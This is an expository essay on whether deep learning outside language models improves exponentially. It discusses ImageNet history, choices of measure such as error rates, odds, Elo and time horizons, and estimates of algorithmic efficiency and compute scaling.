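# Whether deep learning outside language models keeps improving exponentially

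## The question, the fields and the two main positions

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of being given one by a programmer. It uses artificial neural networks, which are made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit passes a number to the next layer through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. "Deep" means that the network has many layers.

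Training is the process of setting the weights. The network receives a photograph, for example, and guesses what it shows. The training program compares the guess with the correct answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first, adjusting each weight slightly so that the network would make a better guess about the same photograph. After millions of such corrections, the network can often name objects in photographs that were not among its examples. The same procedure works with other kinds of data. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes what a network learns as a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from speech sounds to words or from the pixels of an Atari game to joystick positions. One technique could therefore spread through many fields, and the same question applies to each of them. Has deep learning made the field improve exponentially,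 and is it still doing so, or did the field jump once and then level off?

### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a short history from the Computer History Museum, dates the first simple neural networks to the late 1950s and the papers that showed backpropagation could train several layers to 1986. For decades neural networks could not consistently beat other methods, because researchers lacked very large sets of examples and cheap computing power. The web later supplied millions of pictures, and chips designed for 3D graphics (GPUs) turned out to suit the arithmetic of training.

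The examples came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford began it in 2006, and paid online workers labelled the photographs by hand. From 2010 a yearly contest used part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Entrants trained their programs on labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, ran them on new photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret, and sent the answers to a server for scoring. The usual score is the top-5 error, which is the share of test photographs for which none of the program's five guesses at the category is right.

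The best entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010, and the best a year later had 25.8%. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered the neural network now known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had eight layers and 60 million weights. It went through 1.2 million training photographs about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards, in a computer that stood, according to Hsu, in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. (Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 16.4%. That is the figure for an average of five networks that had trained only on the contest's photographs. The winning entry added two more that had first trained on all of ImageNet.)

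2012 is the natural starting year because of how other researchers reacted to the win, not just because of its size. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) records no deep-learning entries in the contest in 2010 or 2011, one in 2012, and almost only deep-learning entries by 2014. The date is still partly a convention. A Swiss network called DanNet had won four image contests in 2011, on smaller datasets, without prompting a similar reaction. Most other fields took up deep learning some years after image recognition did, so their starting years are later.

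### Benchmarks, records and compute

The ImageNet contest is an example of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems over time. The best published score at a given date is called the record, or the "state of the art". Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a system.

Every benchmark has a ceiling, the best score that any system could reach. On ImageNet it is below 100% because some of the labels are wrong. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems are so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer tell them apart. The winning error on ImageNet was down to 2.25% by 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest, but this does not show that computer vision had stopped improving. A field is exhausted when its gains run out although there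 is still room to improve. A saturated benchmark cannot reveal exhaustion because it has no room left for higher scores.

Success means something different in each of the fields that deep learning has entered:

- In image and speech recognition, the system names what a photograph shows, or writes down the words in a recording, with few mistakes.
- In image and video generation, it produces a picture or clip that fits a written request and that people find convincing.
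- In games, it beats strong opponents or outscores skilled human players.
- In protein science, it computes a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, close to what laboratory measurement finds, or it proposes a new protein that does its job in the laboratory.
- In weather forecasting and physical simulation, its prediction lies closer to what instruments later record than a conventional physics calculation does, or comes as close for far less compute.
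- In driving, the car goes further between errors that would need a human to step in.
- In robotics, the machine completes a physical task, ideally in a room and with objects that were absent from its training.

Progress in deep learning is measured in percentages, playing strength, atomic distances, days of useful forecast and miles, which have no common scale. The question of how fast it is improving therefore has a separate answer for each field and measure.

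### What it would mean to improve exponentially

A quantity grows exponentially if it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal stretch of time:

$$Q(t) = Q_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Here $Q_0$ is the starting value and $T$ is the doubling time. For a quantity that should fall, such as an error rate, $T$ is the halving time. A claim of exponential improvement is incomplete without the quantity, the factor and the period over which the factor held.

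The choice of quantity can by itself determine whether progress counts as exponential. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 84.7%, and because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, it could never have doubled. The error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017, halving about every 1.8 years. The ImageNet record therefore looks like a jump followed by a levelling-off when plotted as accuracy, but much more like a steady decline when plotted as error on a logarithmic scale.

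People often treat three claims as one: that scores keep rising, that they rise exponentially, and that this will continue. Rising scores alone prove very little. A field whose yearly gains were 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on would set a new record every year but never gain more than 20 points in total. Exponential growth is a much stronger claim, and supporting it takes several doublings at a steady pace, because an S-curve also starts out nearly exponential before it passes an inflection point and levels off. Even a perfect exponential up to today doesn't show that growth will continue next year unless whatever drove it is still there.

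People also confuse growth in the inputs to AI with growth in its capability. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. That figure is the product of gains from cheaper hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms. They are careful not to say that capability grows tenfold too. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute yields only linear growth in capability. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. There are also cases in between. For example, if capability rose with the tenth root of effective compute, it would still grow exponentially, but by only 26% a year, doubling about every three years.

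The question for each field is whether some quantity that people in the field care about has changed by roughly the same factor every year since deep learning arrived, and whether it still does.

### Exponential growth, or one burst and a plateau

One camp holds that growth is exponential wherever anyone can measure it. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found no domain among those it examined where progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, only one of the trends it measured, for Tesla's driving software, came from outside language models.

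The argument from causes is stronger. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected AlexNet's results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has since grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. They also attribute most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to the accumulation of many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If progress happens this way, there is no special reason for a field to stop after its first jump. ImageNet results are consistent with this for as long as the contest ran. The lowest error rate fell by about 41% in AlexNet's year and by an average of about 32% in each of the next five years, so the improvement in 2012 was larger than average but not exceptional. However, this is only one benchmark over a short period, and it doesn't cover progress after 2017.

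Sceptics often reply that all exponentials eventually turn into S-curves. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that this is technically true, since no process can grow for ever, but finds it an annoying thing to say. His annoyance seems justified, because the observation gives no date for the slowdown. The data may not give one either. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on language models and found the inflection point already in the past, whereas METR had placed any inflection point far in the future. They present this result as evidence that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

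The other camp expects each field to have one burst of progress and then plateau. François Chollet, then at Google and the author of a widely used neural-network library, said of vision and speech in December 2017 that "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus quoted the remark at the start of the 2018 paper. Tsimenidis (2020) puts the view most plainly in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, writing that what had looked like an exponential curve was starting to resemble a sigmoid, or S-curve. The paper's evidence was that cars had come no nearer to full autonomy in cities and that game-playing programs still only played games. At least the claim about driving is out of date, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

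Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a well-known critic of deep learning, argues that networks do well on cases that lie between their training examples and badly on cases beyond them, which is a reason to expect a plateau. He cites an experiment by the company Vicarious on a system that had learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The system failed when Vicarious changed only the height of the paddle. If this pattern is general, one would expect fast gains while new data cover the common cases and slower gains afterwards, because there are always more rare cases.

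Marcus took the argument further in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, where he gave several examples of deep learning falling short. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but by 2022 it had not replaced any. A Tesla had failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. In a 2021 competition at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon for every round, a program built on explicit symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus also warned that the "scaling laws", which relate a model's size and data to its performance, are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did.

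These are serious points about reliability, but they don't show how fast systems are improving. A system can improve exponentially for years and remain too unreliable to work alone. Reducing an error rate from 15% to 0.1% takes a little over seven halvings, which would take about thirteen years at ImageNet's pace. The error rate would fall exponentially throughout that time, but someone waiting for the system to replace radiologists would conclude that progress had stalled. Much of the disagreement seems to come from judging progress in these two different ways.

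Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as deep learning. In his essay, Marcus classes the Go program AlphaGo and the protein predictor AlphaFold 2 as hybrids, because they combine neural networks with older symbolic techniques. Most people would list both among deep learning's greatest successes, and excluding them makes the plateau view much easier to hold.

A plateau can be temporary, because a new method can start another period of rapid improvement, so a field may progress through a series of S-curves. The best evidence for deciding between the two positions would be a long record on a measure that isn't close to its upper limit, showing whether the yearly improvement factor has stayed steady or shrunk.

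### Where language models come in

A language model is a network that learns chiefly by predicting text. The fields listed above count as outside language models because of their tasks, regardless of the network's design. The output is a label for a picture, a picture, a move in a game, a protein, a forecast or a movement. When a language model is used to label photographs, its results therefore count as image recognition, but its scores at writing software or answering exam questions are not relevant to any of these fields.

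This line was clear in 2012 but is less clear now. Developers train general models on text, images and video together, and adapt them to control robots. According to figures METR collected, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of these general models, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. It is hard to tell how much of such a result comes from progress in vision and how much from progress in language.

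The debate about plateaus has also shifted between deep learning in general and language models in particular. By November 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, which credits Marcus with the phrase about hitting a wall, was discussing reports of shrinking returns from pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a vast body of text. It explicitly distinguished this from deep learning in general hitting a wall. One cause it suggests is a shortage of good text, which would not hinder a weather model that learns from measurements of the atmosphere.

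## How the choice of measure shapes the curve

Suppose an image classifier starts with a 32% error rate, which its developers halve every year. Its progress can look flat, linear or exponential, depending on which column of this table one plots.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Halvings so far | Photographs per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 68% | 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 1 | 6.3 |
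| 2 | 8% | 92% | 2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 1% | 99% | 5 | 100 |

If an image classifier's error rate starts at 32% and halves every year, its accuracy rises 16 points in the first year and only one in the fifth, so the accuracy curve flattens. The number of times the error rate has halved rises in a straight line. The number of photographs classified per error doubles every year, which is exponential growth.

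Sarah Constantin had written that progress in image recognition was slowing, because accuracy was gaining fewer points each year. In *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), Constantin withdrew the claim after plotting the negative logarithm of the error rate instead. On that scale, ImageNet progress looked linear, and five of six other image benchmarks clearly kept rising.

### Percentages, errors and odds

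A percentage score is the share $p$ of test items that a system gets right, so it must lie between 0 and 100%. On this measure, "twice as good" means twice as many right answers, which is possible only for a system that starts at 50% or below.

An exponential curve drawn through percentage scores must eventually fail. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog essay, makes this point about four charts by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. One curve tracked how often language models beat human experts at a set of tasks. It doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it was due to pass 100% about seven weeks later. The essay concludes that the models' improvement follows an S-curve. The scores do, but this doesn't show that the models' abilities do too, because a score capped at 100% has to level off however fast the model improves.

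The error rate $e = 1 - p$ cannot fall below zero, but it can halve any number of times. "Twice as good" means half as many mistakes. If the error rate goes from $e_0$ to $e_t$ in $t$ years, the average halving time is

$$T = t \cdot \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(e_0/e_t)}$$

Engineers often count "nines" of reliability instead, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts the error rate tenfold, or about 3.3 halvings. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the number of nines has no upper limit, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. They also give a reason to expect steady halvings. In the scaling laws for language models, multiplying training compute by a fixed factor divides the error rate by a fixed factor. Under the law fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, one halving requires roughly 90 times the compute. At the fourfold yearly growth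 in compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, each halving would take a little over three years.

A third way to express the same score is as odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Their logarithm is the log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The scale has no limit in either direction. "Twice as good" means twice the odds, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds whatever the starting score. Doubling the odds nearly halves the error rate of a system that rarely fails and nearly doubles the score of one that rarely succeeds.

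### ImageNet from 2012 to 2022

ImageNet's top-1 error is stricter than the top-5 error used in the contest: it is the share of photographs for which the program's single best guess is wrong. For AlexNet, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a top-1 error of about 37%. Ten years later, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, reported a Google network with an accuracy of 91.0%, and so an error of 9%. (The comparison is approximate, because AlexNet's figure comes from the test photographs of the 2010 contest.)

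| Measure | 2012 | 2022 | Change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 91% | up 28 points | cannot double |
| Error rate | 37% | 9% | divided by 4.1 | 4.9 years |
| Removable error, if 5 points are unremovable | 32 points | 4 points | divided by 8 | 3.3 years |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1.7 | 10.1 | multiplied by 5.9 | 3.9 years |
| Log-odds | 0.53 | 2.31 | up 1.78 | not applicable |

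The third row allows for ImageNet's ceiling. If a share $e_\infty$ of the photographs is beyond any system, then only the rest of the error can shrink exponentially:

$$e(t) = e_\infty + (e_0 - e_\infty)\cdot 2^{-t/T}$$

The number of halvings depends heavily on this allowance for unremovable error. With no allowance, the error halved about twice over the decade. With an allowance of 5 points, the removable part halved three times, and with 8 points it halved nearly five times, because it would have fallen from 29 points to 1. Some allowance is reasonable, since *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) identified wrong labels on about 6% of ImageNet's validation photographs. But anyone who chooses the allowance after seeing the scores can get almost any halving time.

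The table also cannot show whether progress was steady, because many different curves can pass through the same two points. If all the gains had come by 2017, the five rows would be the same. The contest's top-5 error halved about every 1.8 years up to 2017, much faster than any rate in the table. Progress may have slowed afterwards, or the gap may be partly due to differences in how the two scores behave.

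The scores also do not reflect the larger networks and additional data behind the improvement. The CoCa network had 2.1 billion weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, and its developers also trained it on two other very large collections of images.

### Elo ratings

For games, researchers usually measure playing strength in Elo points, a system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

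$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Dividing the expected score by what is left over for the opponent gives the odds:

$$\frac{E}{1-E} = 10^{d/400}$$

When a program's Elo rating rises at a constant rate, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and gaining 120 points doubles the odds, since $10^{0.3}$ is almost exactly 2. A program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds by $10^{0.125}$, or about 1.33, each year, and doubles them about every 2.4 years.

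The Elo scale has no upper limit and no meaningful zero, so a rating of 2800 is not "twice as good" as one of 1400. The odds of winning, which do have a meaningful zero, come from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player a strength, and Elo is the logarithm of that strength. If strength is a number of lottery tickets, each game is a draw from the two players' combined tickets, and doubling one player's tickets doubles that player's odds.

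Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that papers often describe chess programs as improving only linearly when they could equally have called the improvement exponential. For example, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that chess programs had gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year since 1957, and 242 points for every tenfold increase in compute. It concludes that exponential growth in compute produces only linear gains, whereas economists usually assume a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. But measured by their odds of winning, the programs improved by about 24% a year, and ten times the compute quadrupled those odds, which is a power law. The same conversion works for the paper's result on Go (246 points per tenfold increase), but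 not for its results on weather, proteins and oil drilling, which are measured in other units.

In a contest, the odds are what counts, at least while the opponent has a chance. Thompson and colleagues rate the chess program Stockfish 665 points above the highest rating that former world champion Magnus Carlsen ever reached, which implies an expected score of about 98% against Carlsen at his best. Doubling the odds again would raise this only to 99%. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now beat world champions, so further progress hardly matters for beating people.

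The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* questions whether general capability can be measured well at all. Chess engines beat people partly by finding brilliant moves, but mostly by never making a clear mistake. Few people would call an engine a million times better at chess because it would lose less than one game in a million. Backgammon involves more luck than chess, so the stronger player wins less reliably, and a similar advantage in skill can count as fewer doublings. Most useful work has no opponent. A program that outscores another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about a thousand to one, but few would conclude that it is a thousand times better at writing software.

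### Cost, failures and time

Another approach is to fix the score and measure how much money or compute it takes to reach it. "Twice as good" then means needing half as much, and the amount can keep halving until it reaches physical limits. This avoids the question of how much better 90% is than 80%, because the score never changes. It also separates better methods from bigger budgets. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* cites a set of puzzles on which the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, while a lower-scoring one cost 28 cents. The drawback is that this approach only tracks scores someone has already reached, so a field could appear to improve every year without doing anything new.

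For a system that works continuously, such as a car, the natural measure is the average time or distance between failures. This measure has no upper limit, and "twice as good" means going twice as far before failing. Ord points out that even an infinite value would make sense, because it would mean the system had reached 100% reliability at that particular job.

METR's time horizon extends the idea to tasks of different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, estimated the remaining times, and then gave the tasks to language models. They fitted each model's chance of success with

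$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model is "twice as good" if it succeeds equally often at tasks that take people twice as long. The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but nobody can measure it far beyond the longest tasks in the test. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average. Requiring success 80% of the time made the horizons four to six times shorter, but they still doubled every 204 days. The choice of threshold therefore affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

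Fogelson and colleagues show how such a horizon can grow without limit while the error rate behind it merely approaches zero. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, each with a small, independent chance $\varepsilon$ of a fatal mistake. The longest task that the system completes with probability $q$ then has

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

A system with a 1% chance of failing at each step completes a 69-step task half the time. With a 0.5% chance, it completes 138 steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the 50% horizon, the length of task the system completes half the time. A constant failure rate also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the gap is larger on real tasks.

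Time horizons also depend on who is timed. On a set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio stayed constant, it would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The Effective Altruism Forum essay raises a harder problem, which is that the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, steady gains in ability would show up as exponentially growing horizons.

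*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. The paper combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, using a logistic curve to link capability to scores. The best language models improved roughly linearly on this scale, by 0.55 units a year. But the scale also closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and by the paper's conversion formula, the same yearly gain multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

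### Whether one can always find an exponential

A change of measure can trivially make progress look exponential on any benchmark whose record has kept rising. If we replace each score with 2 raised to the power of the number of years it took someone to reach it, the new score doubles every year by construction, even if the old one has risen by only hundredths of a point.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) builds an index of the state of the art in machine learning and finds that it grew exponentially at a roughly constant rate. How the index is constructed determines what a doubling means in practice.

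*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* states the objection most fully. Claiming exponential growth requires a scale with equal units and a true zero. Celsius has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Test scores are even less suitable, since someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. The essay concludes that benchmarks can show which system is more capable but not by how much. It also notes that METR's horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If horizons measured capability directly, that upgrade would outweigh all previous progress in AI combined.

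This seems right about "capability" in general. The best reply is to choose in advance something people already count, such as dollars, hours or failures, instead of trying to measure capability. These measures have true zeros, and their units are older than the data, so they weren't invented to make the results look good. It may be absurd to say that one upgrade added more intelligence than all earlier research, but a car that went 10,000 miles between failures last year and goes 25,000 now has improved more in one year than in all the years before. The essay comes close to this position, since it recommends arguing about specifics and regards economic measures as the least bad summary.

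There is also a mathematical reason such measures leave less room for manipulation. If a quantity changes by the same factor every year, so do its reciprocal, its square and all its other powers. Whether progress is exponential therefore doesn't depend on whether it is measured in failures per mile or miles per failure. Taking logarithms, as with Elo, or subtracting a constant, as with unremovable errors, can change the answer.

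What to count depends on the use, because an exponential fall in failures doesn't determine how much a user benefits. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers with coding assistants. One checks the assistant's work every few hours and wants it to be right, so the benefit levels off as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and can go on benefiting indefinitely. Someone sorting holiday photographs would barely notice an improvement from 98% to 99%, but a driverless car needs to be much closer to 100%.

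### A working definition

A field shows *sustained exponential improvement* if some quantity meets four conditions:

- It has a true zero and a practical meaning, such as failures, cost, time, or the odds of winning against fixed opponents. People in the field have reasons to care about it other than the shape of its curve.
- The test and the scoring rule stay the same throughout. Any allowance for unremovable error comes from separate evidence, such as a check of the labels.
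- It has doubled or halved at least three times since deep learning entered the field, with enough measurements in between to show the pace.
- The most recent doubling or halving took no more than about one and a half times as long as the first, and the record runs close to the present.

The thresholds are partly conventions. The minimum is three doublings, a factor of eight, because fewer would leave little to compare. The limit of one and a half comes from the standard S-curve, where the doubling that ends at the inflection point takes about 1.6 times as long as the earliest doublings.

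ImageNet's top-1 error doesn't meet this definition because it halved only twice in ten years. Its removable error halved three times only if at least 5 percentage points of the total were unremovable, and even then the two endpoints don't show the pace in between. A field that doesn't meet the definition may still be improving by equal amounts each year, or its record may be too short to judge. If a trend that does meet it depends on separate breakthroughs, as Ge and colleagues suggest for language models, it will last only as long as they keep coming.

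## How much less computing power a fixed result needs each year

The compute needed to reach a fixed error rate on ImageNet halved often enough to count as sustained exponential improvement, at least until 2019, although the error rate itself did not. A fall in the compute needed is called an efficiency gain, and it comes from better network designs and training methods, not from cheaper or faster chips.

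### Fixing the score and counting operations

To measure efficiency gains, researchers first choose a score that some early system reached. For each later year, they find the smallest amount of compute that was enough to train a network to that score. They then plot the logarithm of these amounts against time and fit a straight line:

$$\log_2 C(t) = \log_2 C_0 - \frac{t}{T}$$

Here $C_0$ is the compute needed at the start and $T$ is the halving time. If the points lie close to the line, the compute requirement has fallen exponentially.

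Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to AlexNet. They fixed the score at a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the level a standard re-implementation of a single AlexNet network reaches. The contest entry scored higher, partly because it averaged seven networks. They then retrained later designs and calculated how many operations each needed to match AlexNet, by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs and the number of passes through them.

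AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations to classify a photograph and needed 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, uses 0.39 billion and needed four passes to reach the same accuracy. The number of images per pass is the same for both, so EfficientNet-b0 took (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4), or about 44, times less computing power to train. The table shows the networks that held the efficiency record.

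| Network | Year | Passes needed | Operations per photograph (billions) | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

A 44-fold saving is about five and a half halvings of the computing power needed, or one every 16 months by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Moore's law at its original pace would have given an 11-fold gain in hardware over the same seven years. Efficiency rose unevenly, by only about 2.6 times between 2014 and 2017 and then fourfold in the next two years. The data have too few points to time the first and last halvings closely, but they show no sign of a slowdown by 2019. The record meets most of the working definition of sustained exponential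 improvement, and fails mainly because it ends in 2019, which is too long ago.

The exact saving depends on details of the set-up. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the weight adjustments shrink during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. But nobody had designed those networks to reach 79.1% quickly, so more tuning could only have increased the saving.

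The method also omits a larger gain, AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods, because it only measures progress after a score has been reached. Hernandez and Brown suggest that making a capability possible for the first time may be worth a 100-fold efficiency gain or more.

They found faster gains in games, but over much shorter periods. DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor at Go with an eighth of the compute about a year later, and OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute after two months. Each case is one laboratory improving its own system. (These figures count operations, not the number of games a program must play to learn.)

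### Estimating the rate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took a different approach. Instead of retraining networks, they collected the published ImageNet accuracy, compute and training data of 124 models and fitted one formula to all of them:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year}-2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}}\ln(\text{compute})$$

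$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(\text{year}-2012) + \beta_{\text{data}}\ln(\text{data})$$

$P$ is top-1 accuracy. $C$ and $D$ are the logarithms of "effective" compute and data, which grow when developers use more of either and when methods improve over time. Each logistic term lies between 0 and 1, so either can limit accuracy. If $\sigma(D)$ is 0.86, for example, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 86%.

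The fitted values were 0.159 for $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and 0.154 for $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$, so one year of better methods helped about as much as multiplying compute by $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or 2.8. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the average halving time for required compute was nine months. The 95% interval was 4 to 25 months, so the requirement could be falling by a factor of 1.4 to 8 each year. This interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two estimates don't conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu found no clear improvement in how well methods used data.

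The formula assumes that methods improve at the same rate every year, so the nine-month figure is an average over the decade. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether the pace was constant, so the estimate does not show whether the improvement was steadily exponential or slowing.

"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" also divides the credit for higher accuracy between methods, compute and data. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, giving AlexNet more compute before better methods credits compute with a different share than the reverse order does. The paper therefore uses Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, an influential network of 2015, methods accounted for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. From AlexNet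 to the much larger ViT-e, methods accounted for 42%, compute for 44% and data for 15%. Epoch AI, the research group that published a summary of the work, puts the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% methods and 10% data. The formula holds the yearly improvement in methods constant, so their smaller share in the ViT-e comparison is not evidence that progress in methods slowed.

### How much the choice of threshold matters

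Erdil and Besiroglu object that Hernandez and Brown's method depends heavily on the score one fixes. They used their own formula to calculate the halving time for several scores:

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The longest and shortest times differ more than tenfold, and the fitted values show why. For the methods of 2012 and ImageNet's own 1.28 million training photographs, $\sigma(D)$ is about 0.86, so no amount of compute would have reached 88%. When the compute requirement starts out infinite or nearly infinite, any improvement in methods makes it seem to fall very fast.

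But almost all of the tenfold difference comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a factor of 1.5. Hernandez and Brown also checked a harder score directly, a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They found that the computing power needed to reach it fell tenfold over four years, or halved every 17 months, which is close to their result for AlexNet's score. The method therefore seems fairly reliable for scores well below the record but close to useless near it.

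### What one halving of the error costs

Efficiency gains make old results cheaper. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, looked at the cost of new ones. From 1,058 papers they extracted error rates and compute in five areas of deep learning. For ImageNet they had 51 networks with usable figures, and the logarithm of the error fell by 0.11 for each unit of the logarithm of compute:

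$$\text{error} \propto \text{compute}^{-0.11}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{compute} \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{error}}\right)^{9}$$

Halving the error therefore takes $2^9$, or 512, times as much compute. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to between 128 and about 15,000 times as much compute.

This exponent is based on the compute for a single pass through the network, not for the whole of training. Only 13 ImageNet models came with enough detail about their training hardware to estimate their training compute. These gave an exponent of about 14, which means that halving the error takes some 16,000 times as much compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which also uses training compute, implies that halving the part of the error that comes from too little compute takes about 90 times as much. Halving the part that comes from too little data would take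 roughly 60,000 times as many photographs.

In theory, reducing error could take much less compute. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Thompson and colleagues argue that a deep network's weights must also grow in proportion to its data, so the network must be four times as large. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so halving the error takes 16 times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 4. They take the gap between this and the observed exponent of 9 as a sign that much better methods may exist.

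They also added the year to the regression to test whether better methods explained the apparent effect of compute. The exponent didn't change, and three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed result halves about every 11 months, which is between the estimates of nine and 16 months.

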